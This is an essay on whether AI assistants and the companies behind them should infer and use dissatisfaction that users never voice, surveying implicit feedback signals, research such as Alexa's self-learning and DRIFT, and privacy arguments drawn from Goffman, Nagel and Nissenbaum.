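# Should AI assistants act on dissatisfaction that users never voice?

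## What unvoiced dissatisfaction is and how systems read it

Unvoiced dissatisfaction is discontent with a system's output that the user has not expressed in a complaint or rating. It occurs with AI assistants (chat programs such as ChatGPT, voice assistants, coding tools), as it did earlier with search engines and recommendation feeds. Companies can try to infer it from what users do. People disagree about whether they should, partly because the inference is often wrong and partly because a correct inference reveals something the user did not choose to say.

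Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a letter disputing one charge on her phone bill. The draft is long and disputes the wrong charge. She writes "thanks, that's great", but a minute later she rewords her request, gets much the same draft, and closes the window. She never clicked thumbs-down, and the only opinion she typed was praise. Still, most people reading the log would guess that she left without a usable letter.

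Her visit contains two kinds of evidence. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-down or a complaint. An implicit signal is behaviour that software records and somebody then interprets as evidence of what the user thinks. Her "thanks, that's great" is positive explicit feedback, but her second request and her exit are implicit signals that suggest she was dissatisfied. In *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering*, Shou, Bo and colleagues (2020) note that explicit feedback takes extra effort from the user and implicit feedback takes none. This is largely why implicit feedback appeals to companies. The team, mostly at Microsoft, needed millions of training examples in many languages for a search engine's question-answering feature. Human judges were too expensive, but the logs of user behaviour already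 existed.

### The signals

| Signal | What the software records | Usual reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | How long a user stays on an item before moving on | Long means interest, short means a poor match | Confusion; a fact found at a glance |
| Skip | The user passes over a song, video or post | No interest | Wrong moment; already seen |
| Abandonment | The user leaves a search, feed or conversation without any further action | Failure | The need was met; the doorbell rang |
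| Reformulation | The user asks for the same thing again in other words | The answer missed the point | A change of mind about what to ask |
| Regenerated answer | The user presses the button for a fresh answer to the same request | The first answer was not good enough | A wish to compare versions |
| Edit kept or undone | Whether the assistant's text or code survives in the user's work | Kept means useful, undone means wrong | Kept unread; undone because plans changed |
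| Swearing | Obscene or insulting words | Anger at the assistant | Habit; testing the program |
| Pause | A gap before the next message or action | Doubt or difficulty | Careful reading; making tea |

The right-hand column matters even for swearing, which looks like the least ambiguous entry. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that customers could talk to through Amazon's Alexa. Offensive language was among the kinds of user reaction least tied to the bot's errors, and they suggest this is because some people swear at a bot to see what it will do. They also found that users who had already shown dissatisfaction were more likely to turn offensive even after a good reply. So an insult can express real discontent that the bot's last reply didn't cause.

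Reformulation is ambiguous in a different way. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) treat repeated rephrasing as a sign of discontent and continued follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction, since a good answer can prompt curiosity. But dissatisfied people often do more than rephrase. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had 107 people mark the responses in their own ChatGPT conversations that had disappointed them and recall what they did next. They reused or lightly paraphrased the prompt 29 times and gave more detailed or direct instructions 122 times. Software that looked only for the same request in other words would miss most of these further attempts.

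The mix of signals also depends on the product. Web search has long relied on clicks, but a voice assistant that speaks its answer leaves little to click on. Kiselava, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, therefore added voice commands, touch gestures and signs of how people were reading the screen. (How accurate such predictions are is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

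### Good abandonment

Leaving is the most common signal, since every visit ends. A user who leaves a search without clicking may have no reason to click or search again because the results page itself met their need. For example, somebody who types "1 USD in GBP" can see the exchange rate at the top of the page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called this good abandonment and argued that search engineers had been wrong to count leaving without a click as failure, on the assumption that the user had found nothing worth clicking.

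The three researchers, all at Google, sampled abandoned queries from a week of the company's 2008 logs in the United States, Japan and China. They counted a query as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours, then judged by hand whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The share they judged definitely or possibly answerable ranged from 19% for searches on computers in Japan to 55% for searches on phones in the United States. These figures are upper bounds by design. The researchers judged that the pages Google had actually returned clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the answerable queries on phones and 56% on computers. This was still a judgement about the pages, because the logs did not record what users had wanted or whether they got it.

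Users sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they had abandoned their searches, some of them as they were leaving, and found that this was true of one abandonment in five.

Clicks do not reliably show whether a user is satisfied. Shou and colleagues give an example from the answer box at the top of a results page. One user asked for a child's normal body temperature, got a passage that answered the question, and clicked nothing. Another asked about adults, got the same passage about children, and clicked through to the source, presumably to look for the right figure. The traditional reading, which treats a click as a sign of satisfaction and no click as a sign of dissatisfaction, gets both cases wrong. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiselava and colleagues, 2016) explains that most measures of search satisfaction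 rely on clicks and dwell time, but in good abandonment the user is satisfied without clicking.

This is the normal case for a chat assistant. The whole answer is on the screen, so a satisfied user has nothing left to do. If the phone-bill letter had been perfect, the woman might have copied it, typed "thanks, that's great" and closed the window. Without her second request, her actual visit could look identical to that one.

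### What people say and what they do

The conflict in her log is between what economists call stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they choose or do. The usual argument for trusting revealed preferences is that saying something commits a person to little. She said the letter was great, but she did not behave like someone who had a great letter. However, behaviour reveals a preference only together with assumptions about which options the person saw and what they believed about them. She might have closed the window because she disliked the letter, because she had given up on assistants in general, or because her train had arrived. The word "revealed" makes an observer's inference sound like something she disclosed. Stated preferences can also mislead, because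 people sometimes give praise out of politeness.

### Three grades of silence

"Unvoiced" covers at least three situations, and arguments about one often fail for another.

Dissatisfaction can be *indirect*, meaning that the user's words convey it without complaining. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, received a sales pitch, and replied "SHORTER". The reply only gives an instruction, but it makes the user's dissatisfaction clear.

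Discontent can be *behavioural*, showing only in what the user does, such as asking again, undoing the edit, or leaving. The line between behavioural and indirect discontent is blurry. Another user in the same data asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got ten, and wrote "5 more". The user had marked the list of ten as dissatisfying, although the request for more reads like enthusiasm.

Dissatisfaction can also be *masked* by polite words, as when the phone-bill user says thanks. The record is then misleading as well as incomplete. If she had left right after saying thanks, she would have looked like a satisfied customer in the log.

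See and Manning's data suggest that users who don't complain about a bad answer aren't always hiding dissatisfaction. In a random sample of 100 exchanges with the chatbot Chirpy Cardinal, they found 53 in which the bot had made an error. Users immediately expressed dissatisfaction in only 8 of those 53, but some of the others seem to have been more amused than annoyed, and explained things to the bot, such as what cleaning a room involves.

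Much of the research labeled "implicit" is about indirect discontent, where the user did say something. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, open with the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The categories of negative feedback they adopt are rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for clarification. Their positive category includes "Great job!" Apart from rephrasing, nearly all of this is a user telling the assistant what was wrong or right with the answer. It is implicit only in that the user typed it into the chat instead of pressing a rating button. Liu and colleagues found such feedback in more than half of the user messages late in long conversations, which is good evidence that people talk back to assistants but applies only weakly to people who keep quiet.

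The phone-bill conversation shows how badly a scheme of this kind can handle masked discontent. It would count "Thanks, that's great" as praise for the draft letter. The scheme also attaches each user message to the response immediately before it, so if the assistant had answered the thanks with "You're welcome!", the repeated request would count against that reply, and the bad letter would still be rated as good. Mixed messages cause a similar but smaller problem. One user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which praises the answer and complains that it is unfinished, and the annotators had to choose one label.

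Saito and colleagues come closer to capturing the less explicit grades of dissatisfaction. Using conversations that Kim and colleagues had collected, they counted a message as dissatisfied whenever it followed a response that the user had marked as dissatisfying, whatever the message said. But this method misses dissatisfaction when the user doesn't send another message. Kim and colleagues had found that in about 34% of cases, dissatisfied users didn't try to fix the problem in a further prompt, and some of them ended the conversation.

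The grades also matter for the ethics. An assistant that shortens its answer after a user writes "SHORTER" is following an instruction, and hardly anyone objects to that. The serious disagreement is about dissatisfaction that users showed only through their actions, or hid.

### Four uses of the inference

Once software has concluded that a user is unhappy, the company can do several quite different things with the conclusion.

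A system can measure dissatisfaction. Lin and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, had the language model GPT-4 derive ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction from conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. For a new conversation, the model scores each sign 0 if it is absent and 1 to 10 if it is present, according to how much it probably mattered to the user. The overall score, from −100 to 100, is the satisfaction points minus the dissatisfaction points. It is meant to help find weak spots in a product and compare versions of it in A/B experiments, which show different versions to different groups of users.

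A system can respond to signs of dissatisfaction. When a user's words matched a list of dissatisfied phrasings, the chatbot Chirpy Cardinal apologised, changed the subject or ended the conversation, depending on the phrasing.

A system can *store* signs of dissatisfaction. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to print the profile that fed into new chats. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the result, which classed 30 of the last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as "bad interaction quality". The printout did not include how the messages were scored, so "bad" may not have meant that the user was unhappy. It does show that a consumer product can keep roughly this kind of tally on a person who hasn't asked for it.

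Unvoiced dissatisfaction can also be used to *train* a model. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a score, called a reward signal, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a test that code must pass, from people outside the conversation who compare answers, or from users' behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor uses behaviour to train its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests the new version and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both changes are what one would hope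 to see from a better model, but dissatisfied messages would also fall if more users gave up without writing, so the rise in kept edits is more reassuring.

Real systems combine these uses. In *Exploring User Dissatisfaction*, Mahato, Kumar and colleagues (2024) flagged conversations in which users were unhappy with a smartphone assistant, sorted them by cause for the engineers, and generated new training data from them. They credit this system with improving the assistant, which went from completing 83.1% of tasks to 92.6% in under two years.

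One can reasonably approve of some of these uses and reject others, because a mistake affects different people in different ways. Suppose the software wrongly labels the phone-bill user as unhappy. If the company is only measuring dissatisfaction, one average changes very slightly, though the same mistake about everyone would make the average worthless. If the assistant responds, she gets an unnecessary apology, which she can see and ignore. If the company stores the label, it may affect her later chats, and she may never learn why. If the company trains on it, the error slightly changes a model that serves everybody, and she cannot undo it.

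Correct inferences also differ in how they affect her. A monthly count of failed letters, without names, exposes nothing about her. An assistant that answers her thanks with "You don't seem happy with that" shows her that her politeness did not hide her dissatisfaction. If a profile records that she says thanks when she is annoyed, she might object because it is accurate.

Once a detector exists, it is also hard to keep its uses separate. See and Manning's group built theirs so that their chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, could react to dissatisfaction during a conversation. They then used an extended version to label past conversations, and trained a second model on those labels to predict which of the bot's possible replies will annoy the user, so that the bot can avoid them. A user who would welcome an apology from the bot has not obviously agreed to have their conversations used this way.

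## The view that systems should act because most users never complain

Most defenders of acting on unvoiced dissatisfaction build search engines, voice assistants or language models. They rarely treat it as a question of principle. They need to know which answers were bad, almost nobody tells them, and the logs already hold a good deal of evidence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Few users rate an answer or complain about it.
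2. The users who do differ from the ones who don't.
3. Asking everybody would interrupt people, and many would answer politely instead of frankly.
4. A company that heeds only ratings and complaints therefore improves its product for the vocal, while everyone else puts up with bad answers or leaves.
5. Behaviour and the wording of ordinary messages cover many more people, so the company should learn from those as well.

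Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) also conclude in *Reading Between the Lines* that people already reveal what they think of an assistant in the messages they type, so companies should study those messages instead of requesting more ratings.

### How many people rate anything

People in the field often say that 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this figure from a guide on the website of Nebuly, which sells chatbot analytics. Companies' own logs are a better source. Nam and colleagues sampled 372 professional developers at Google who used a coding assistant in the company's programming environment over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, with a thumb up or down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of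 the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message.

These are shares of messages, not of people. The 200 ratings at Google fell in about 120 conversations, so between a handful and about a third of the developers may have rated something. The estimate that only 1 to 3% of *users* ever give feedback could easily be too low. For a company trying to find its bad answers, though, the tiny share of messages that get feedback matters more.

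Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and gets 60 ratings, 40 up and 20 down. Those ratings are compatible with anything from 20 to 9,960 bad answers. A manager who reports that two thirds of users were happy has assumed that the silent ones resemble the raters. The best argument for the view may be that a company that declines to interpret silence usually ends up interpreting it anyway. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, and they counted every answer without one as a negative example. Users give hearts on purpose, but the researchers still assigned a meaning to the 99.9% of messages that had none.

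### Who speaks up and who leaves

The hearts at Meta also clustered in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and users often added one to end a chat warmly. Someone who asks for a tax threshold is unlikely to send a heart, however good the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real assistant conversations by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, similarly warns that users choose whether to give thumbs ratings, so the conversations they rate may differ from typical use.

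*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about conversations with assistants that had gone wrong. Many reworded the request, started a new chat, or fixed a poor answer themselves rather than complain. Some went to a competitor. One said, "I hop around because one of them will probably solve it." Giving up was especially common among the five inexperienced users, several of whom hadn't known they could give feedback. Sixteen volunteers can't establish how common any of this is. But if novices generally complain less, a product that improves in response to complaints will improve mainly for people who already know how to use it.

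The economist Albert Hirschman described the general pattern in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer whose product gets worse can exit, by buying elsewhere, or use voice, by complaining to the firm. Loyalty keeps some customers from leaving at once, which gives them a chance to complain. When customers exit, the firm loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have made the most useful complaints. Hirschman also saw that rival firms can trade unhappy customers for years without noticing their losses, because new customers replace the ones who leave. People who switch between AI assistants fit this description well.

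Hirschman's book gives this view only partial support. It explains why a firm shouldn't assume that silent customers are content, but it is largely concerned with making complaints easier and more effective, rather than with having the firm work out unspoken complaints for itself.

### Why not just ask?

Nam and colleagues found that the developers they studied mostly ignored the thumb buttons beside every reply, and attributed this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. A question from a voice assistant is harder to ignore, and so more annoying. Amazon's engineers wanted to correct misheard requests without checking each time because, according to *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019), asking would be "an added friction".

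People who do answer may also be too kind. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested this in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999). Thirty people did a task with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical second one, or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it higher and more uniform ratings than the others did, much as people are kinder when an interviewer asks them to rate the interviewer. Thirty more people showed the same pattern with computers that spoke. These were small experiments with old machines, and people who use chatbots daily may be blunter. If the effect persists, an assistant that asks "Was this helpful?" is less likely to get a frank reply. But politeness also distorts what software can infer, as the phone-bill user's thanks showed.

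There is also evidence that poor design causes some of the silence. Sharma and colleagues built a version of a chat interface with six aids for giving feedback, and the 20 people who used both it and ChatGPT gave more and better feedback with the aids. *Constraining Participation* (2024) proposes a larger change, in which companies would discuss with different publics what language models are for, instead of concentrating on fitting outputs to users' preferences. Both proposals weaken the argument that companies must infer dissatisfaction because users don't complain. Still, people who have volunteered for a study of feedback are more likely to give some than a developer with a deadline. Better design would probably reduce the silence but seems unlikely to end it.

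### What the wording of messages adds

Nam and colleagues looked for dissatisfaction in the Google developers' ordinary messages. They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the tone of each message on a five-point scale, and they treated the rating as a judgment of the reply just before it. The model kept rating pasted error logs as angry, so for messages rated negative they had a model separate out the developer's own words and rated those again. About 7% of all messages were rated negative and 1% positive.

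Their claim of "more than 13 times" compares the 8% of messages with a detectable tone to the 0.6% of replies rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It does not mean that the method reached 13 times as many users, or that it was right each time. The automatic label matched human readers' labels in 75% of cases, and in 85% for the negative class. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a weak correlation of 0.15).

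The method can judge a reply only if the user writes again, so it excludes conversations with only one user message, which were a third of the total. The sample also included only people who had made more than ten requests. A developer who tried the assistant twice, got nonsense and never came back would be missing from the data. The study therefore mostly misses the people Hirschman described, who leave without complaining, but it does offer a way to learn more from those who stay.

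### Training on dissatisfaction

Wang and colleagues go beyond measuring dissatisfaction. Their method, DRIFT, trains a model on answers that seem to have disappointed people. They observe that dissatisfied users leave more evidence than satisfied ones because they reply with corrections, while satisfied users often just end the conversation. About 12% of the 88,920 ChatGPT conversations in WildFeedback are labeled "dissatisfied" and 5% "satisfied".

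GPT-4 assigned those labels by scoring the text with Lin and colleagues' method, and nobody asked the users. The share also depends heavily on the detection method. Sharma and colleagues quote a figure of 3.89% for the share of about a million ChatGPT logs that contained feedback, while Wang and colleagues mention another team's estimate of about 30%. The 12% figure therefore comes from one detector and excludes people who left without saying anything.

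The training works like this:

1. Start with a small open model and train it briefly on 491 cases in which a user disliked one answer and liked the revised one.
2. Take a request together with the answer that disappointed the user.
3. Have the model write a fresh answer, after showing it the whole conversation, including the user's unhappy message, and telling it to improve.
4. Treat the fresh answer as "chosen" and the disappointing one as "rejected", and adjust the model to favour the first over the second.
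5. Repeat with the adjusted model, which writes new fresh answers.

The adjustment uses a standard formula, direct preference optimization. For each of the two answers, the formula divides the probability the model now gives it by the probability a frozen reference model gives it, then takes the logarithm. It subtracts the rejected answer's result from the chosen answer's and multiplies the gap by a constant, β, which controls how strongly the gap counts. A logistic function converts this to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that number. If the model still matches the reference, the gap is 0, the logistic function gives 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If training has raised the multiplied gap to 2, the function gives 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the model toward its own fresh answers and away from the ones that users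 disliked.

No step in this loop checks whether the new answer is better than the old one. A small model writes the new answer to replace ChatGPT's, and its main advantage is that its input includes the complaint. Wang and colleagues prove that the method should keep improving the model, but the proof assumes that the chosen answer is better by some margin often enough, so the evidence that the method works has to come from experimental results.

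They tested versions of the Qwen2.5 model with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). WildBench scores answers to difficult requests from real users. AlpacaEval2 reports how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. It also gives a rate corrected for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. The "after" rows show the best run for each model size on the real user data.

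| Model | WildBench score | AlpacaEval2 win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before | 48.66 | 37.69% | 39.73% |
| 7B after DRIFT | 51.69 | 46.64% | 42.72% |
| 14B before | 55.08 | 36.65% | 43.58% |
| 14B after DRIFT | 58.37 | 48.76% | 45.42% |

WildBench scores rose by about 6% for both model sizes. Win rates rose by 9 and 12 percentage points, but only by about 3 and 2 after correcting for length. For the smaller model, most of the corrected gain came from the brief first stage on 491 cases. The abstract's slightly larger figures for the 14B model come from a synthetic dataset that was scored by GPT-4 and contains no user dissatisfaction. DRIFT did beat two rival training methods, so the disappointing answers do seem useful, though the improvement is smaller than the headline figures.

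These tests may also undervalue the signal, because language models do the judging. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared a model's revisions with and without user feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem significantly more often, but a strong language-model judge frequently failed to recognise the corrected answer and rewarded general style changes instead. This is a serious reply to Liu and colleagues' finding that user feedback is noisy training data. Cursor trains its coding model live in the same hope that users' reactions contain something other judges miss.

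### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

The studies by Nam and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both depend on what users wrote. An older case, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, is closer to dissatisfaction that users never voice, because the system learned from people who just tried again. For example, a customer says "play Imagine Dragons", but Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and replies that it can't find them. Some customers give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some repeat the name more clearly. Ponnusamy and colleagues realised that the system could use some customers' successful repeats to correct the same misheard request for all the others.

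Their system did this in five steps:

1. It cut three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, meaning runs of requests to one device with gaps of no more than 45 seconds.
2. It translated each request into a standard form, so that "play Despicable Me" and "put on Despicable Me" counted as the same thing.
3. It marked the end of each session as a failure if the customer had cut Alexa off with "stop" or had given up after an error message. It marked every other session as a success.
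4. It counted, over all sessions, how often each request led to each other request, to success or to failure.
5. For each request, it looked for a later request through which customers were most likely to reach success. If that route beat the original's own chance of success, the system stored the later request as a replacement.

Take the paper's example, in which Alexa hears "Despicable Me" as "stickable me". Customers then go on, equally often, to repeat themselves with the same result, to try one of two other wordings, or to fail. Both other wordings always lead to a request for the album *Despicable Me*, which succeeds. Repeating only puts the customer back at the start, so of the three ways out, two end well, and the chance of reaching the album successfully is two thirds. The original request never succeeds directly. So the next time Alexa hears "stickable me", it plays *Despicable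 Me*. (Mathematicians call this kind of model an absorbing Markov chain: fixed odds of moving between states, plus end states that nobody leaves.)

In a live test lasting over two weeks, the replacements reduced defects, meaning requests that seemed to leave customers dissatisfied, by more than 30%. Three months after release, about 12 replacements improved the outcome for every one that worsened it. Software counted the defects, but human judgments gave similar results in a later check. In Liu, Guo and colleagues' *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, human annotators and Amazon's defect detector both assessed 20,000 exchanges. Rewriting reduced defects by 19.8% by the detector's count and 17.1% by the annotators'. By then Alexa was rewriting about 5% of all requests.

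The system also learned some wrong corrections. It learned to replace "play Carter Five by Lil Wayne" with "Carter Four", probably because at some point Alexa couldn't play the newer album and customers settled for the older one. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* describes the same problem with people who give up on a song and choose a current hit. The logs record what these customers accepted, which the system treated as what they had originally wanted. The third step also counted it as a success when a customer quietly sat through the wrong song, so the system learned from one kind of silent dissatisfaction but treated the rest of the silence as contentment.

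Later versions had to deal with the effects of their own corrections. Suppose the system replaces "play theme" with "play Team by Lorde". Customers stop complaining, so "play theme" now appears to work in the logs. The system then drops the replacement, and the failures return. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, fixed this by tracking which requests came from customers and which from the system, and by weighing how well each replacement had performed. This reduced defects by 23 to 31% across six languages compared with the earlier model.

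Liu, Guo and colleagues also report that about 93% of the feedback on defective exchanges was implicit. The figure seems to strongly support listening to more than complaints, but it depends on what counts as implicit. They include interruptions and "stop", whereas the 2019 paper had classed "stop" as explicit. Under either definition, customers very rarely said what was wrong.

### Is fixing a fault for everyone different?

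One objection is that the Alexa case justifies repairing a fault using signals pooled from many users, but not reacting to one person's hidden displeasure. Someone could be glad that Alexa learned to play Imagine Dragons and still dislike an assistant that remarks on their mood.

Pooled learning doesn't need to be right about any particular customer, because one customer's odd session has little effect among many others. It also exposes very little. The 2019 system's table held "play maj and dragons" and its replacement, with no record of who had been annoyed. Customers can benefit from pooled learning without ever hearing what the software concluded about them.

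However, pooling doesn't remove every reason to object. The system still has to process each person's session, and someone who objects to that may not be reassured that it processed millions of others too. It also corrects individuals' requests without telling them, so someone who asks for *Carter Five* and gets *Carter Four* may assume that they were unclear. Pooling also favours the majority. Ponnusamy and colleagues (2022) concede that for rare or personal requests, the pooled model learns whatever the larger group meant.

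Because of that last weakness, companies turn to individual records. "Play maj and dragons" has one sensible correction for everybody, but "play imagine" may mean John Lennon's song to one customer and Ariana Grande's to another. So Amazon added an index for each user, built from that person's past requests, and gave it priority over the shared index when confidence in both was high enough.

Some faults in chat assistants affect every user, while others depend on the user. Code that doesn't run is broken for everyone, and signals pooled across users can help to find and fix it. An answer that is too long for one reader may suit another, and a company that learns only from pooled signals will settle on the average taste. The Alexa results are good evidence for using pooled signals to fix shared faults. They offer much less support for tracking one person's displeasure, but Amazon had sensible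 reasons for moving from pooled signals to individual tracking, and other companies will have them too.

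## The view that what users keep back should not be used

The opposing view is that companies should not record or use displeasure that a customer never voiced. An assistant should act on what users ask for and tell it, and treat the rest as their own business. The best arguments for this view come from sociologists and philosophers who wrote about how people treat each other, and not all of them apply to software.

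### Why people keep things back

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the expressions people "give" from those they "give off". People give expressions on purpose, mostly in words. They give off expressions through anything else they do that others can treat as a symptom of what they think. The phone-bill user's thanks were an expression given, while the second request and early exit were expressions given off.

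Goffman observed that people check each other's words against their behaviour, because words are easier to control. In one of his examples, a woman in Shetland served local dishes to a visitor, listened politely when he said he liked them, and watched how eagerly he ate to see whether he meant it. Goffman also observed that when somebody's performance slips, the audience often makes an effort to pretend not to have noticed, so that everyone can carry on. But he was describing manners rather than defending them, and he doesn't suggest that the hostess wronged her guest. Anyone who cites him against software that interprets behaviour still has to explain why it is worse for software to do this than for the hostess.

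The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends such manners in the title essay of *Concealment and Exposure* (Nagel, 2002). Two academics meet at a party, and both know that one has recently given the other's book a bad review. They chat about house prices, because if either said what he thought, they would have to quarrel. Nagel thinks acknowledgement matters a good deal even when everybody already knows the facts, because once somebody says a thing aloud, the others have to respond to it. He argues that such forms of reticence are not dishonest, "because the conventions that govern them are generally known". By that standard, saying "thanks, that's great" about the letter is not lying.

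Nagel's argument is strongest against an assistant that says "You don't seem happy with that." It is much weaker against a company that silently counts bad letters, since his two academics also know something and don't mention it.

J. David Velleman gives a deeper reason for caring about self-presentation in "The Genesis of Shame", in *Self to Self* (Velleman, 2020). A dog scratches whatever itches, so its itches are always public. People can choose which impulses to act on, and through those choices they present themselves in a way that others can understand and deal with. This isn't deception, because everyone knows that people have impulses they don't act on. Velleman concludes that people have an interest in being recognised as creatures who present themselves, and that this matters more to them than any particular image. He explains shame as anxiety about losing that recognition. *Two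 Notions of Shame* (2014) rejects this as a theory of shame, but the point about self-presentation could hold even if his account of shame is wrong. Software that discards a user's "thanks" as noise and considers only the fact that the user left ignores something the user did on purpose.

Andrei Marmor's "What Is the Right to Privacy?" (2015) bases a right on this interest. Rumbold and Wilson's *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018) summarises the right as protecting a "reasonable measure of control" over how people present themselves, including the freedom to show different sides to different people. Whether somebody violates it depends mostly on how they obtained the information, and less on what they now know. The word "reasonable" limits the right a good deal. Nobody can fully control how others see them, and Marmor thinks nobody should have too much control.

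Susser (2016), in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, objects that people don't just control information but also try to shape how others interpret what they reveal. This describes the phone-bill user fairly well. By saying thanks, she invited a kinder reading of her second request but didn't hide it.

Ian Carter offers a reason not to look into what people keep back, even when doing so is easy. In "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011), he asks why people should treat each other as equals when they differ so much in their ability to reason and choose. He answers that once a person has a certain minimum of these abilities, respect requires others to stop measuring those abilities and treat the person as opaque. Carter calls this opacity respect.

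However, Carter is writing about abilities, which don't include annoyance at a letter. His later work also narrows the idea. In *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, he accepts that this restraint suits some contexts and not others. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) responds to the objection that it would forbid people's ordinary assessments of one another, partly by asking less of individuals than of the state. His work therefore offers little support to a user who merely wants to hide disappointment, but more to one whose profile records that she is slow to understand or gives up easily.

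### The argument in steps

These writers don't share a theory, but one can build an argument from their work:

1. People have a serious interest in deciding, within reason, which of their feelings they show and to whom.
2. Conventions such as polite thanks serve that interest, and using them is not dishonest.
3. A user who says thanks instead of complaining has made such a decision and kept her dissatisfaction back.
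4. Software that works out her dissatisfaction from her behaviour, so that a company can act on it, takes some of that control away.
5. Taking it away requires more than the company's finding it useful. Normally it requires her agreement.
6. Without that, the company should not use what she kept back.

Under this view, an assistant may still use what users say to it. The phone-bill user addressed her second request to the assistant, so the assistant may use it to write a better letter and may compare it with the first request to see what she changed. But the company may not mark her visit "annoyed" and then use that label.

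Premise 3 seems the weakest. She may have typed "thanks" out of habit, without deciding anything. The inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed often hadn't known they could give feedback, so they weren't deliberately withholding it. A defender can reply that a company can't tell from its logs which silent users meant to be silent, and should therefore assume they all did. This rule is cautious, but novices would bear most of the harm, because they'd keep getting bad answers.

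One might also doubt premise 1 where the audience is a program, because people may not present themselves to a chat window. Experiments by Nass and colleagues suggest that they do to some extent, since participants were polite to computers. But the program may be the less important audience. Someone who doesn't care what a chatbot concludes about her mood might care a lot about the company's staff seeing that conclusion, or about it turning up in her next conversation.

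### When a request becomes evidence about mood

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity deals with this kind of movement. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum (2007) points out that confidentiality in law and medicine is the most familiar example. A patient tells a doctor things that the doctor may discuss with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticizes the theory but calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

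Applying the theory means identifying who a flow of information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is sent. In the phone-bill case, almost all of these change once software scores the user's mood.

| Element | She asks for a letter | Software scores her mood |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | Software that derives the score |
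| Recipient | The assistant | Analysts, a stored profile, or a training system |
| Kind of information | A disputed charge | Irritation, and her habit of hiding it |
| Terms | She gets a letter | Whatever the company has decided |

The theory therefore treats the mood score as a new flow. Her willingness to describe her phone bill doesn't settle whether the new flow is acceptable. It may still be, if people who ask for help generally expect the helper to check whether the help worked. (What users do expect is a matter for surveys, which a later section covers.)

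The theory is hard to apply to raw behaviour. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses bare GPS coordinates, which seem to escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. A nine-second pause is similar. People have no norms about who may time their pauses, although they have strong ones about who may discuss their feelings. To cover unvoiced dissatisfaction, the theory's norms have to apply to what the company infers from the pause.

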